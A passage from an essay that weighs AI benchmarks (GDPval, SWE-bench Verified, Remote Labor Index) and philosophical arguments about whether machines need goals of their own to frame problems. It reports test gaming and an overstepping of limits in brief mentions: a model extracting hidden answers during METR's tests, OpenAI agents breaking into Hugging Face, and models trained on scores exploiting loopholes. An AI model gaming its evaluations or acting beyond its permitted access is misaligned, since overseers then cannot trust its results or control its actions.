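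The inference from these tasks to the whole occupation is weaker than the judging. GDPval excludes work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people. The clinic manager would most likely hear about the bus from a patient, and GDPval leaves out such conversations. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on GDPval and two similar benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but they conclude that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that a model could take over a whole profession.

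### What the auditor no longer had to decide

Shipper illustrates how much a GDPval prompt settles in advance with a task in which a bank auditor has to check the accuracy of reported figures on financial crime risk. Before the model starts, somebody has made the following decisions.

| Question | What the prompt specifies |
|---|---|
| What should the auditor examine? | Risk metrics for two quarters of 2024, in one spreadsheet |
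| Should she check everything? | No, a sample |
| How sure does she need to be? | 90% confidence, with a tolerable error rate of 10% |
| Which changes look suspicious? | Those above 20% between the quarters, especially very large ones |
| Which other entries deserve attention? | Zeros in both quarters, and two metrics with higher risk weightings |
| Where is trouble likely? | Five business units with past issues, two lines of business and three countries |
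| How widely should she look? | Across every division and subdivision |
| What should she hand over? | A marked-up copy of the spreadsheet and a new one with two tabs |

The model still has to calculate the sample size and the changes, and pick rows that satisfy all the criteria together. It also has to interpret the 10% tolerable error rate, which in auditing is normally the largest share of wrong entries the auditor could accept. If she expects to find none, she needs the smallest sample $n$ for which $0.9^n \le 0.1$, which is 22 rows. Somebody who mistook the 10% for a survey's margin of error would calculate $1.645^2 \times 0.25 / 0.1^2$ and check 68 rows.

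Both formulas assume that the auditor picks rows at random, but the prompt requires her to pick the ones that look risky. That may well be the better way to find errors, though it doesn't give her 90% confidence about the rest of the spreadsheet. An experienced auditor might ask her manager whether he wanted to find errors or to have that confidence, but GDPval is a one-shot test that doesn't allow questions.

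Shipper is right that the prompt contains a lot of human judgement, but some of it is easier to supply than he suggests. The five units with past issues are probably in the bank's earlier audit files, where a model with access could find them. The bank could also use nearly the same instructions next quarter without repeating the judgement that went into them. Every does something similar. One of its automated processes for making slide decks relies on 24 packaged sets of instructions and 18 scripts.

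To test the effect of specifying less in the prompt, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find particular data, how to approach the problem and what format to use. GPT-5 did worse, and they report that it struggled to work out the missing context.

The result partly supports Shipper. The experiment didn't test people on the shortened prompts, and they would surely have done worse too, since nobody can match a format they haven't heard about except by luck. GPT-5 is also more than a year old. And the shorter prompts still specified the job, so the experiment measured how well the model could complete a frame somebody else had chosen.

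### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainer

Software repairs can be graded automatically. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source programs, each with tests that a correct repair should pass. In practice, a repair also has to satisfy the program's maintainers, who decide whether to merge it into the official version.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the two standards. Four maintainers of three of the programs reviewed 296 repairs by AI models and 47 by people, without being told which were which. All the human repairs had already been merged into the real programs, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its repairs accepted scores 50%.

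On this scale, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points lower than the tests' scores. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI repairs that passed the tests. Some of these had only faults of style, but others broke another part of the program or failed to fix the original problem.

An earlier METR study, from 2025, tested one model on 18 larger jobs, for which the human solutions changed over 500 lines on average, compared with 17 in the later study. METR's own staff reviewed the code and judged that none of what passed the tests was ready to merge as it stood.

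The tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that also works. When METR's maintainers reviewed some repairs that had failed the tests, they found valid repairs for only 1 of 27 problems, so in this sample the tests erred mainly by being too lenient.

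METR adds that its result doesn't show a limit on what models can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, and better prompts might have fixed many of the faults. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now a year old. Models seemed to be improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the tests, but this depended on which models METR included.

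The study measures how much a frame can leave out. The maintainers cared about things like readable code and the other parts of the program, and the tests covered only some of this. But the study provides little evidence about choosing problems, because the models and the human developers all worked on problems that somebody had already reported.

### A client with a brief

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaves more for the worker to decide. It consists of 240 projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The average project took a professional 28.9 hours and cost about $630. Evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as at least as good.

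In one project, the client supplies a recorded voiceover and asks for an animated advertisement of about a minute that explains how a tree-care company works and makes viewers trust it. The worker has to decide what viewers will see, so has much more freedom than the auditor had. But the client has already decided that the company needs an advertisement.

When the index appeared in 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to this standard. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, also the highest figure on Scale Labs' leaderboard, and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5, from before the evaluators had graded every project.) Part of the rise comes from a higher spending limit, which went from $30 a project to $150 for Fable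 5, and from a second agent that now criticises the work and sends it back for improvement.

In results a few months apart, leading models matched experts on about 85% of GDPval's tasks but less than a sixth of these projects. Whether AI has reached the level of human professionals therefore depends on the work in question.

The low score shouldn't be attributed to poor framing, though, because agents can fail at carrying out the work whatever their judgement is like. Scale Labs analysed the failures of earlier agents and found that 45.6% of the failed projects had poor-quality work and 35.7% were incomplete, with videos that broke off early, for example. Others had corrupt files, or a house whose design changed from one view to the next.

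The index also shows how much scores depend on the judge. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about earlier models. It then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the score from human evaluators, and gave Anthropic's Opus 4.8 more than twice the score they did. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed, which a judge won't catch if it can't operate the design software.

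### The case for parity

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, a comment in *Nature* in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that current language models have general intelligence. They think critics demand too much, because no human is perfect or good at everything, and nobody denies people general intelligence for that. People judge one another's intelligence by how they perform across a range of subjects, and Chen and colleagues argue that the models meet the same standard.

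The human standard in the Remote Labor Index comes from hundreds of freelancers, each working in their own speciality. A single freelancer who attempted all 240 projects, which include jewellery designs and sound effects, would probably fail at most of them. A model that completes 15.8% of the projects may already be more versatile than any individual, even though the relevant specialist would beat it on nearly every project.

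Societies also rely on framed tests to certify people. A law student becomes a lawyer partly by answering questions that examiners wrote, with the relevant facts included. Accepting this evidence from a person but rejecting it from a machine looks like a double standard.

One reason to treat people and models differently is that an examiner can leave out whatever almost everybody can do. A medical exam doesn't check whether the candidate would notice that the patient had left the room. We can safely assume that people who know enough medicine to pass would notice, but a model might have an unfamiliar mixture of strengths and weaknesses. Professions don't rely on exams alone for people either. New doctors, for example, spend years working under supervision. This justifies testing models on more things before trusting them, but it gives no reason to expect them to fail.

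Most people also work inside frames that others have set. The assistant who writes the clinic's reminders can be very good at his job even though the manager chose the task. The professionals who graded GDPval rated 89% of its tasks as well specified, meaning about as clear and detailed as they would expect in real life, and only 8% as underspecified. Reviewers had already removed unclear tasks, which must have raised the 89% figure, but the ratings are still evidence against the idea that the prompts contain far more hidden help than an ordinary employee gets.

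If a job consists mainly of assigned tasks, a model that matches experts on a fair sample of them has most of what it needs to match experts at the job. It would also need to point out occasionally that a task is pointless, as a good assistant would with the reminders. GDPval and SWE-bench give no credit for this.

The *Nature* argument and the modest reading of Shipper's argument are compatible. Chen and colleagues hold that a system can be intelligent without setting its own goals. A system could meet their standard for general intelligence even if its GDPval score did not measure how well it would choose a problem.

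### Achilles and the tortoise

In Every, Shipper compares the succession of benchmarks to one of Zeno's paradoxes, in which Achilles gives a tortoise a head start in a race. Each time he reaches the place where the tortoise was, it has moved on a little, so it seems he can never catch up. In Shipper's version, AI is Achilles and people are the tortoise. Whenever a model masters a benchmark, people change the frame and the scores drop back towards zero.

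But Achilles does catch the tortoise. If it starts 50 yards ahead and he runs ten times as fast, he has to close gaps of 50 yards, 5 yards, half a yard and so on, which add up to about 55.6 yards. There are infinitely many gaps, but he closes them all in a finite time because each is a tenth of the one before.

The same arithmetic applies to benchmarks. If models take a time $t$ to master one benchmark, and each later benchmark lasts only a fraction $r$ as long as the one before, the time they need for the whole endless series is:

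$$T = t + rt + r^2t + \dots = \frac{t}{1-r}$$

With $t$ at 24 months and $r$ at one half, models would master every benchmark in the series within 48 months. If each benchmark lasted as long as the one before, they would never master them all. An endless supply of harder benchmarks therefore keeps people ahead only if the benchmarks also last. If designers took six months to produce a new test and models mastered it in one, people would have no unbeaten test for six months out of every seven.

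Models have progressed at very different rates on recent benchmarks. They got most of the way through ARC-AGI-3 in six months, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index was still failing more than four-fifths of the projects after eight months. There is no steady ratio for calculating when models will master a benchmark.

Shipper gives up the comparison at the end of his essay and calls it "a confused thought experiment". In his view, the model was never competing with people, because it wins the race and then waits for somebody to tell it what to do next. That may be so, but he then needs a reason other than the succession of benchmarks to think that people will always decide what comes next.

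### Moving the goalposts

The claim that there will always be a harder benchmark is impossible to refute if any hard test will do. A designer could ask for next year's lottery numbers, which no model or person could predict. The claim becomes interesting only when the new test must be one that experts pass and models fail. It could then prove false, because designers might look for such a test and not find one. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, suggested in 2024 that being unable to find one would be the sign that artificial general intelligence had arrived.

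A failed search is never conclusive, since someone might still find the right test. But if many capable people with a reason to find it had tried for two years without success, it would be unreasonable to keep insisting that such a test existed.

Critics could also accuse Shipper of moving the goalposts. It is unfair to add a requirement only because a model has met the old one, but a test can fairly be replaced if it left out part of the ability all along. The two can look the same from outside, but we can tell them apart by checking whether anybody stated the requirement beforehand.

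By that standard, Shipper does fairly well with his Senior Engineer benchmark. Before any model had mastered it, he wrote that the next version should also cover deciding to rewrite, moving to the new program and judging the result. If a model passes that version, he can't then say he meant something else.

However, he also predicts that afterwards "a new edge will appear that was not obvious before", which nobody can check without a time limit. He could predict, for instance, that within a year of a model passing the next version, engineers will have found another part of their work at which they reliably beat it.

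### What a test of framing would need

An experiment that gives a model a clinic's records and no assigned task would need to guard against lucky or fashionable answers. "Send reminders" will be right for many clinics, so a model could score well by saying it every time. The designers could write the files in pairs that differ in a single document. In one file, a notice reports that the bus to the clinic has stopped running, and in the other, it reports only new seats. A model would get credit for a pair only if it answered correctly for both files, so giving the same answer to both would earn no credit.

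Some files should describe a clinic where nothing needs doing, because a good framer can leave things alone. Others should omit the decisive fact, which a receptionist can supply if the model contacts her without being told to. Existing tests seldom check whether a model seeks out missing information, which is how the real manager would have found out about the bus.

Experienced managers would have to take the same test, with the same files and the same chance to ask questions. The experimenters should also give the managers and the models an ordinary task, such as planning a reminder system. If a model did better than 90% of the managers at planning reminders but better than only 30% at finding the problem, that would be good evidence for the empirical claim. If the figures were 90% and 88%, that would be evidence against the claim, at least for clinics.

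The designers chose the answers in the invented files, so a further stage should use real clinics. Researchers could randomly assign clinics to follow either a model's recommendation or an experienced manager's, and a year later count how many sick people had seen a doctor. This would be slow and expensive. Somebody would also have to decide that seeing a doctor was the right thing to count, though patients and staff could agree on that before the trial began.

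The designers would need new clinics for every round, because developers would soon train models on the old ones. If models kept choosing as well as experienced managers at clinics they had never seen, Shipper could still point out that people had set up the trial and wanted the patients treated, but that would no longer be a claim about who was better at finding the problem.

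## Whether choosing what matters requires goals of one's own

If a model chose projects for clinics as well as experienced managers do, a defender of the claim about ends could say that it was only borrowing the managers' sense of what matters. On this view, a being can't have its own sense of what matters unless it wants something for itself. Philosophers have argued for versions of this claim since long before language models existed, but they disagree about what a machine lacks. Some think it is concern for how things turn out, others a commitment to being right about the world, and others a life to lose. An argument for one of these versions may not support the others.

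### Computers that don't care

The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn", which is where Without Why's *AI's Indifferent Intelligence* starts. He was explaining why computers couldn't understand ordinary language. Lancaster University's lecture notes *The Prospects for AI* give some examples. In the sentence "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", a reader needs to know something about raincoats and bathtubs to tell which was wet. In another example, Khoja sees the moon at the bottom of a well and tries to fish it out. His hook catches on a rock and then breaks loose, and he falls on his back. From there he sees the moon in the sky and is proud of having put it back.

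Current language models can explain both the sentence and the story, so Haugeland's case now depends on what he called *existential holism*, the idea that understanding can draw on a reader's whole sense of who they are. Someone who has taken credit for something that would have happened anyway may wince at Khoja's pride. A computer has no reason to wince because, according to the lecture notes, it has no sense of self that experience could diminish or enlarge.

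*Haugeland's understanding* (2025) applies this to language models. It argues that understanding anything requires care and the capacity to take responsibility, and it rejects "additive" theories of understanding. These theories treat caring as an addition to an ability to process language that people and machines might share. If Haugeland was right, caring changes what understanding is, and people and machines have no such ability in common.

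This may be a good account of the word "understanding", but an account of a word doesn't predict that an indifferent system will do badly at the clinic. Epoché Magazine (2023) does give a reason to expect this. It argues that people's concern for their own future compels them to be right about the world, while nothing compels a computer to be. Indifferent people are often careless. A manager who doesn't mind whether patients recover will probably accept the first neat explanation of why they stay away.

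But indifference makes people careless largely because care takes effort they would rather spend on something else. A chess program doesn't care about winning, yet it doesn't play dull positions carelessly. One of Kirgis and colleagues' research agents cut its exploration short, rather as a person who didn't care might, but that may have been a lack of skill, which better training could fix. Even the Epoché article allows that people might one day make computers give a damn.

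### Reckoning and judgement

In *Reckoning and Judgment*, a summary of a talk, Brian Cantwell Smith divides intelligence into two kinds. *Reckoning* is the calculation at which computers excel. *Judgement* is dispassionate, deliberative thought that is grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action and is appropriate to the situation. Smith expected reckoning systems to change the world, but he thought nothing in the AI of the time came close to judgement.

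His definition of judgement requires commitment as well as the ability to tell what matters when no rule settles it. A system without commitment therefore lacks judgement by this definition, however well it performs. That leaves open whether such a system would also be worse at finding the clinic's real problem.

Drossbucket's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022) quotes an example from Smith's book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Somebody tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A, but a trickster has just swapped the stick, so the computer copies the file to the trickster's stick. The same trick could fool a person, but Smith's complaint is that the computer can't even distinguish "the stick in the drive" from the particular stick the user meant. A being with judgement knows the difference between a thing and a description of it, and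 *defers* to the world when its description and the world disagree.

An engineer could make the computer check the stick's serial number, but a trickster could copy that too. Each new check only adds to the description. The clinic's target has the same problem, because "fewer missed appointments" describes what the manager wants only as long as nobody removes patients from the list. Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden answers during METR's tests, so its output fitted the description "passes the tests" even though it hadn't done the work the tests were for.

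Smith has identified a real weakness, but wanting things for oneself doesn't cure it. The assistant who edits the patient list does so because he wants things for himself, including the bonus. He lacks a commitment to the patients actually getting treatment. As Smith's word "dispassionate" also suggests, his argument supports requiring a framer to care about the truth, which is different from requiring it to have ends of its own.

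Some current systems defer to the world in their behaviour. A coding agent that expects its repair to work will still run the program, and will change the repair if the program crashes. Smith would ask whether the agent grasps that there is a world behind the error message, but it is hard to say what would count as evidence. Drossbucket similarly can't always tell whether Smith is describing a specific mechanism or a broad vision for others to fill in. The book also likens judgement to *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, which includes prudence and even virtue, a standard that many clinic managers would not meet.

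### Staying alive

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, gives a biological account of what machines lack. An organism is *autopoietic*, meaning that it makes itself. A cell builds proteins and membranes, which maintain the conditions it needs to build more. Its first goal is to keep doing this, and nobody gave it that goal. A bacterium swimming towards food therefore acts on its own behalf, although Jaeger doesn't think it needs thoughts or intentions to do so. An algorithm, in his view, always acts on behalf of somebody else. It can have a purpose, and even choose among tasks without direct supervision, but the purpose comes from outside.

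Jaeger also uses Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. He argues that an algorithm's whole world consists of its instructions, its computing environment and its data, all already well defined. The algorithm therefore has only one frame and can't switch to another.

In Jaeger's argument, "frame" means everything the system can represent. A task is much narrower, and a model can change tasks without changing the format of its data. It can treat the clinic's records as a problem of forgetfulness and then, after reading the bus timetable, as one of transport. In this wide sense of "frame", people may have only one too, which is whatever human senses and brains can register. Jaeger could answer that people form new concepts when the world surprises them. That does set people apart from a program with a fixed list of categories, but a model that searches the web or questions a receptionist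 also takes in facts that nobody had prepared for it.

The argument from formality also seems to rule out things that algorithms already do. Jaeger concludes that no algorithm can deal with ambiguity, because a purely formal construct has no double meanings. Yet language models explain puns. He would call this mimicry, but mimicry is good enough for a manager who needs somebody to find the problem, as long as it does find it.

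His stronger claim is that only self-maintaining things have anything at stake. He predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come from a biological laboratory. The scientists might choose what their creature likes to eat, but on his account it would still be an agent, because it would keep itself alive. So his objection to machine agency must rest mainly on machines' lack of self-maintenance, rather than on the outside origin of their goals.

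But self-maintenance explains very little about judgement. A bacterium has its life at stake but couldn't run a clinic, whereas the manager can run one even though her life doesn't depend on whether patients turn up. Jaeger could reply that the manager's concern for her patients grew out of the concerns of a living thing, which is probably true, and that nothing without such concerns could have developed it. That second claim would need an argument that no other route is possible, and the fact that evolution produced framers by one route doesn't show this.

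### The toddler and the balloon

In his essay for Every, Shipper distinguishes an *agent*, who acts on another's behalf, from *agency*, the ability to act independently. He thinks AI systems are agents with almost no agency, and contrasts them with a toddler who has a red balloon. The toddler wants to hold the balloon in front of a fan, poke it with a fork and stuff it out of the window. The toddler is worse than a language model at nearly every task adults care about, but he has goals of his own and acts on them without being prompted.

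The toddler wants something, but he is a poor example of judgement. He may not see that the fork will end the game, and he couldn't be trusted to choose a clinic's projects. He does show that inquiry starts with something mattering to someone, just as people look into missed appointments only if the absences bother somebody.

Shipper makes a better argument elsewhere in the essay. People bring wants and concerns to every situation, and these change what they see. A manager who worries about her patients may notice the new timetable as she walks past the bus stop, though nobody asked her to look. Shipper adds that a model can take up such a perspective only when somebody prompts it. But if that is the difference, a prompt is enough to remove it, and the important question is how much the prompt has to contain.

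Shipper also writes that the situation won't change until models become "ends in themselves". In Kant's ethics, that phrase describes beings whom nobody may treat merely as a means. A machine could pursue its own goals without having that moral status, and Shipper's argument about framing depends only on the goals.

### Acting for somebody else

Lawyers and doctors exercise judgement for other people all the time. Suppose a man asks a lawyer to draft a will that leaves his house to a cat sanctuary. She dislikes cats and thinks he is doing it to spite his son. A good lawyer would do more than write down what he asked for. She would find out that the sanctuary is in debt and would have to sell the house, ask whether he wants the cats to live there or only to benefit from the money, and suggest a trust instead of a simple gift. She would be changing the task he gave her, but guided by his goals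 rather than her own.

A doctor's own goals could easily get in the way of judging what matters for a patient. If she values long life, she may press a treatment on a patient who would prefer a shorter life spent at home. When a patient is unconscious, a good doctor goes by what he would have wanted or, failing that, by the standards of her profession, and not by what she wants for herself.

As with the trustee who manages a child's estate, a defender of the claim about ends can say that the lawyer understands her client because she has wanted a home of her own. That explanation is about where her knowledge comes from. A model has read a great many accounts of what homes mean to people, and researchers could test whether reading is enough. They could give a model and several lawyers the same first interview with each of a hundred clients, and ask them to predict what each client will decide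 once the client has heard all the relevant facts. If the lawyers did much better than the model with clients whose wishes were unusual, that would be some evidence that wanting things oneself teaches something that text doesn't.

The lawyer also needs a motive to do her work well, such as her fee or her pride. A machine needs something to play this role, but training can make it reliably do what serves its user without making it want anything for itself.

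A more practical difference is that the lawyer can lose her licence, whereas a model loses nothing when its advice turns out badly. Haugeland's emphasis on responsibility is most convincing here. Responsibility gives the client a reason to want a person to sign the document, but it doesn't show that this person would have thought of the trust.

As *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* argues, any criterion of thinking has to apply to people and machines alike. If a machine can't judge because it has no stake in the outcome, then neither can a lawyer who doesn't care what happens to the cats. A critic who replies that the lawyer can judge because she wants other things, such as a holiday, has to explain how those wants help her with the will.

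Having a goal nobody else set, having something to lose and being able to choose well turn out to be largely separate.

| Who is acting | Who set the goal | What they lose if it fails | Could they choose a clinic's projects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bacterium seeking food | Nobody | Its life | No |
| A toddler with a balloon | The toddler | Some fun | No |
| A manager the clinic's owners hired | The owners | Perhaps her job | Yes |
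| An AI agent | The user | Nothing | Only a test can tell |

### Whether language models have desires

So far we have assumed that present systems want nothing. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether that is true. They look for internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act, because most theories of belief and desire require some combination of the two.

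They find good evidence for the representations. In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. They then trained a second program, called a probe, to work out the position from the model's internal activity alone. The probe classified squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%, so the model's activity carried information about the board.

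The evidence about desires is less clear. According to *interpretationism*, a system has a desire if the best explanation of its behaviour includes that desire. Coding agents seem to be good candidates for having desires in this sense. They break a task into parts, write a plan, run tests and change the plan when a test fails, and the natural explanation is that they want to satisfy the user's request. According to a rival theory, *representationalism*, the system also needs internal states that play the right part in producing its behaviour. Researchers can investigate these states by looking inside the system.

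Goldstein and Levinstein give several reasons for caution. The user sets the agent's goal, each session starts without any memory of earlier ones, and training may leave a patchwork of tendencies instead of a coherent set of goals. They consider instability the most serious problem, since a small change in a prompt's wording can make a model behave very differently. Someone who thinks models have goals can reply that every conversation produces a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem, or that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the variety. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open, but note that Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue directly that models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions.

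The weakest of these objections is that users set the goals, since an employee may sincerely want to finish a report she would never have thought of writing. Instability is a much better objection, and it matters even to someone with no interest in machine desires. A manager whose diagnosis of the clinic changed whenever somebody reworded the question would not be showing good judgement, whatever she wanted. An evaluator could test a model for instability by giving it the same clinic's files with twenty differently worded requests and counting how often it named the same problem.

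The claim about ends gains little support whether or not coding agents have desires. If they do, then a machine can have desires, and the claim excludes machines only if it also requires something else, such as feelings or a life. If they don't, they still set themselves intermediate goals and revise their plans, so that part of framing doesn't require desire, and the claim would have to be limited to final goals.

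Whether a machine has desires also bears on whether anyone could wrong it. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the view that harming something consists partly in frustrating its desires, though they add that harm may also require something more, such as consciousness.

### Values as filters

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, accepts much of Jaeger's biology but reaches a different conclusion about what language models can do. He agrees that values began with organisms that have to maintain themselves, and that language models have no such drive. If a data centre loses power, the model stops and does nothing to restore the supply. A model's goals come from its users. He also infers that models have no feelings, because nothing in a conversation can threaten or support their existence. He doesn't, however, restrict feelings to biological organisms in principle.

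But Heylighen also explains what values do. An animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids a poison that might have killed it. Its sense of taste acts as an internal selector, rejecting the berry before natural selection can eliminate the animal. Evolution added many other internal selectors, including pain, fear and curiosity, and people add social norms. These selectors also direct attention, so an animal notices a predator and ignores most of the landscape. Heylighen therefore describes values as *relevance filters*.

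An agent needs a filter because it can't examine every possibility and evaluate them all afterwards. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a game of chess could go in this many ways:

$$30^{60}\approx 4\times 10^{88}$$

A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take $10{,}000^{500}=10^{2000}$ forms. Any real agent has to ignore nearly all of these without looking at them, and Heylighen argues that it can do so only if its experience already favours some over others.

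On his account, language models acquired their filter from human writing. People write about what they care about, so a model that learns to predict their writing also learns what somebody with those cares would notice. It ends up with acquired preferences but no drive of its own. The claim about ends fails to distinguish making the filter, which required somebody's stakes, from using it, which a system without stakes can do.

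The filter will have the blind spots of the people who wrote the text. If most people who write about running clinics drive to work, a model that learned from them may give buses too little weight. Values alone also aren't enough to identify the cause of a problem. The manager had always wanted her patients to see a doctor, but she couldn't have learned from that alone that a bus had stopped running.

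Heylighen is too confident that the learned values will hold. Discussing Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns everything, including people, into paperclips, he says there is zero probability that a language model would suggest using human flesh, because the idea is so alien to what it has learned. But developers also train models to raise scores, and Heylighen himself warns that this rewards exploiting loopholes. Sol's cheating suggests that a model's learned sense of which steps are acceptable can fail. Learned values can be good enough to pick out what is relevant without being reliable enough to trust with a powerful system.

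### Whether a person will always be in charge

Shipper could accept all this and still hold that somebody has to give the system its purpose. In Every he writes that any artificial general intelligence from the major laboratories will have a person directing it towards a goal, which may be as narrow as persuading more of a web page's visitors to buy something or as broad as finding new scientific ideas. He sees hints of play, boredom and rebellion in current models, but says developers curb them because they build the models for people's benefit.

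This is plausible as a prediction about what companies will build. Heylighen similarly argues that technologies survive by being useful, so the market favours submissive systems, even to the point of flattery. Companies have no obvious reason to pay for an agent that would rather pursue its own goals than do the work it is given.

Shipper's own explanation, though, suggests that machines could have goals of their own, since developers wouldn't need to damp down a tendency that a machine couldn't have. He also leaves open that this might happen, saying only that things will stay as they are "unless and until" models pursue their own goals. The prediction covers the major laboratories, but a researcher elsewhere may want to build something more like the toddler. Wanting an obedient system also doesn't guarantee getting one, as OpenAI found in July 2026 when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

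Some commercial incentives favour less human direction. A bank has no use for an auditing system with interests of its own, but it would like one that needs fewer instructions. It will prefer a product that works out the sample size to one that needs it specified, and later one that also works out which figures need auditing. The machine can take over more and more of the framing in this way while a person remains in charge at every stage.

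Shipper's premise could stay true for ever while people did less and less of the framing, because giving a system a goal is not the same as framing its task. A director who says "keep the people of this district healthy" has left nearly all of the framing to the system. It would have to find out about the bus, consider whether to hire a minibus, and decide what to count and for how long. The system would be the framer, since it chose the frame and could revise it, though the director could overrule it. Shareholders have roughly this relation to the managers of a company, and nobody infers that the managers have no judgement.

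The director could still switch the system off, and patients could complain to her and get her dismissed. These are good reasons to keep a person in charge, and a legislature could require it. They would be just as good if the machine were better than the director at finding out why patients stayed away.
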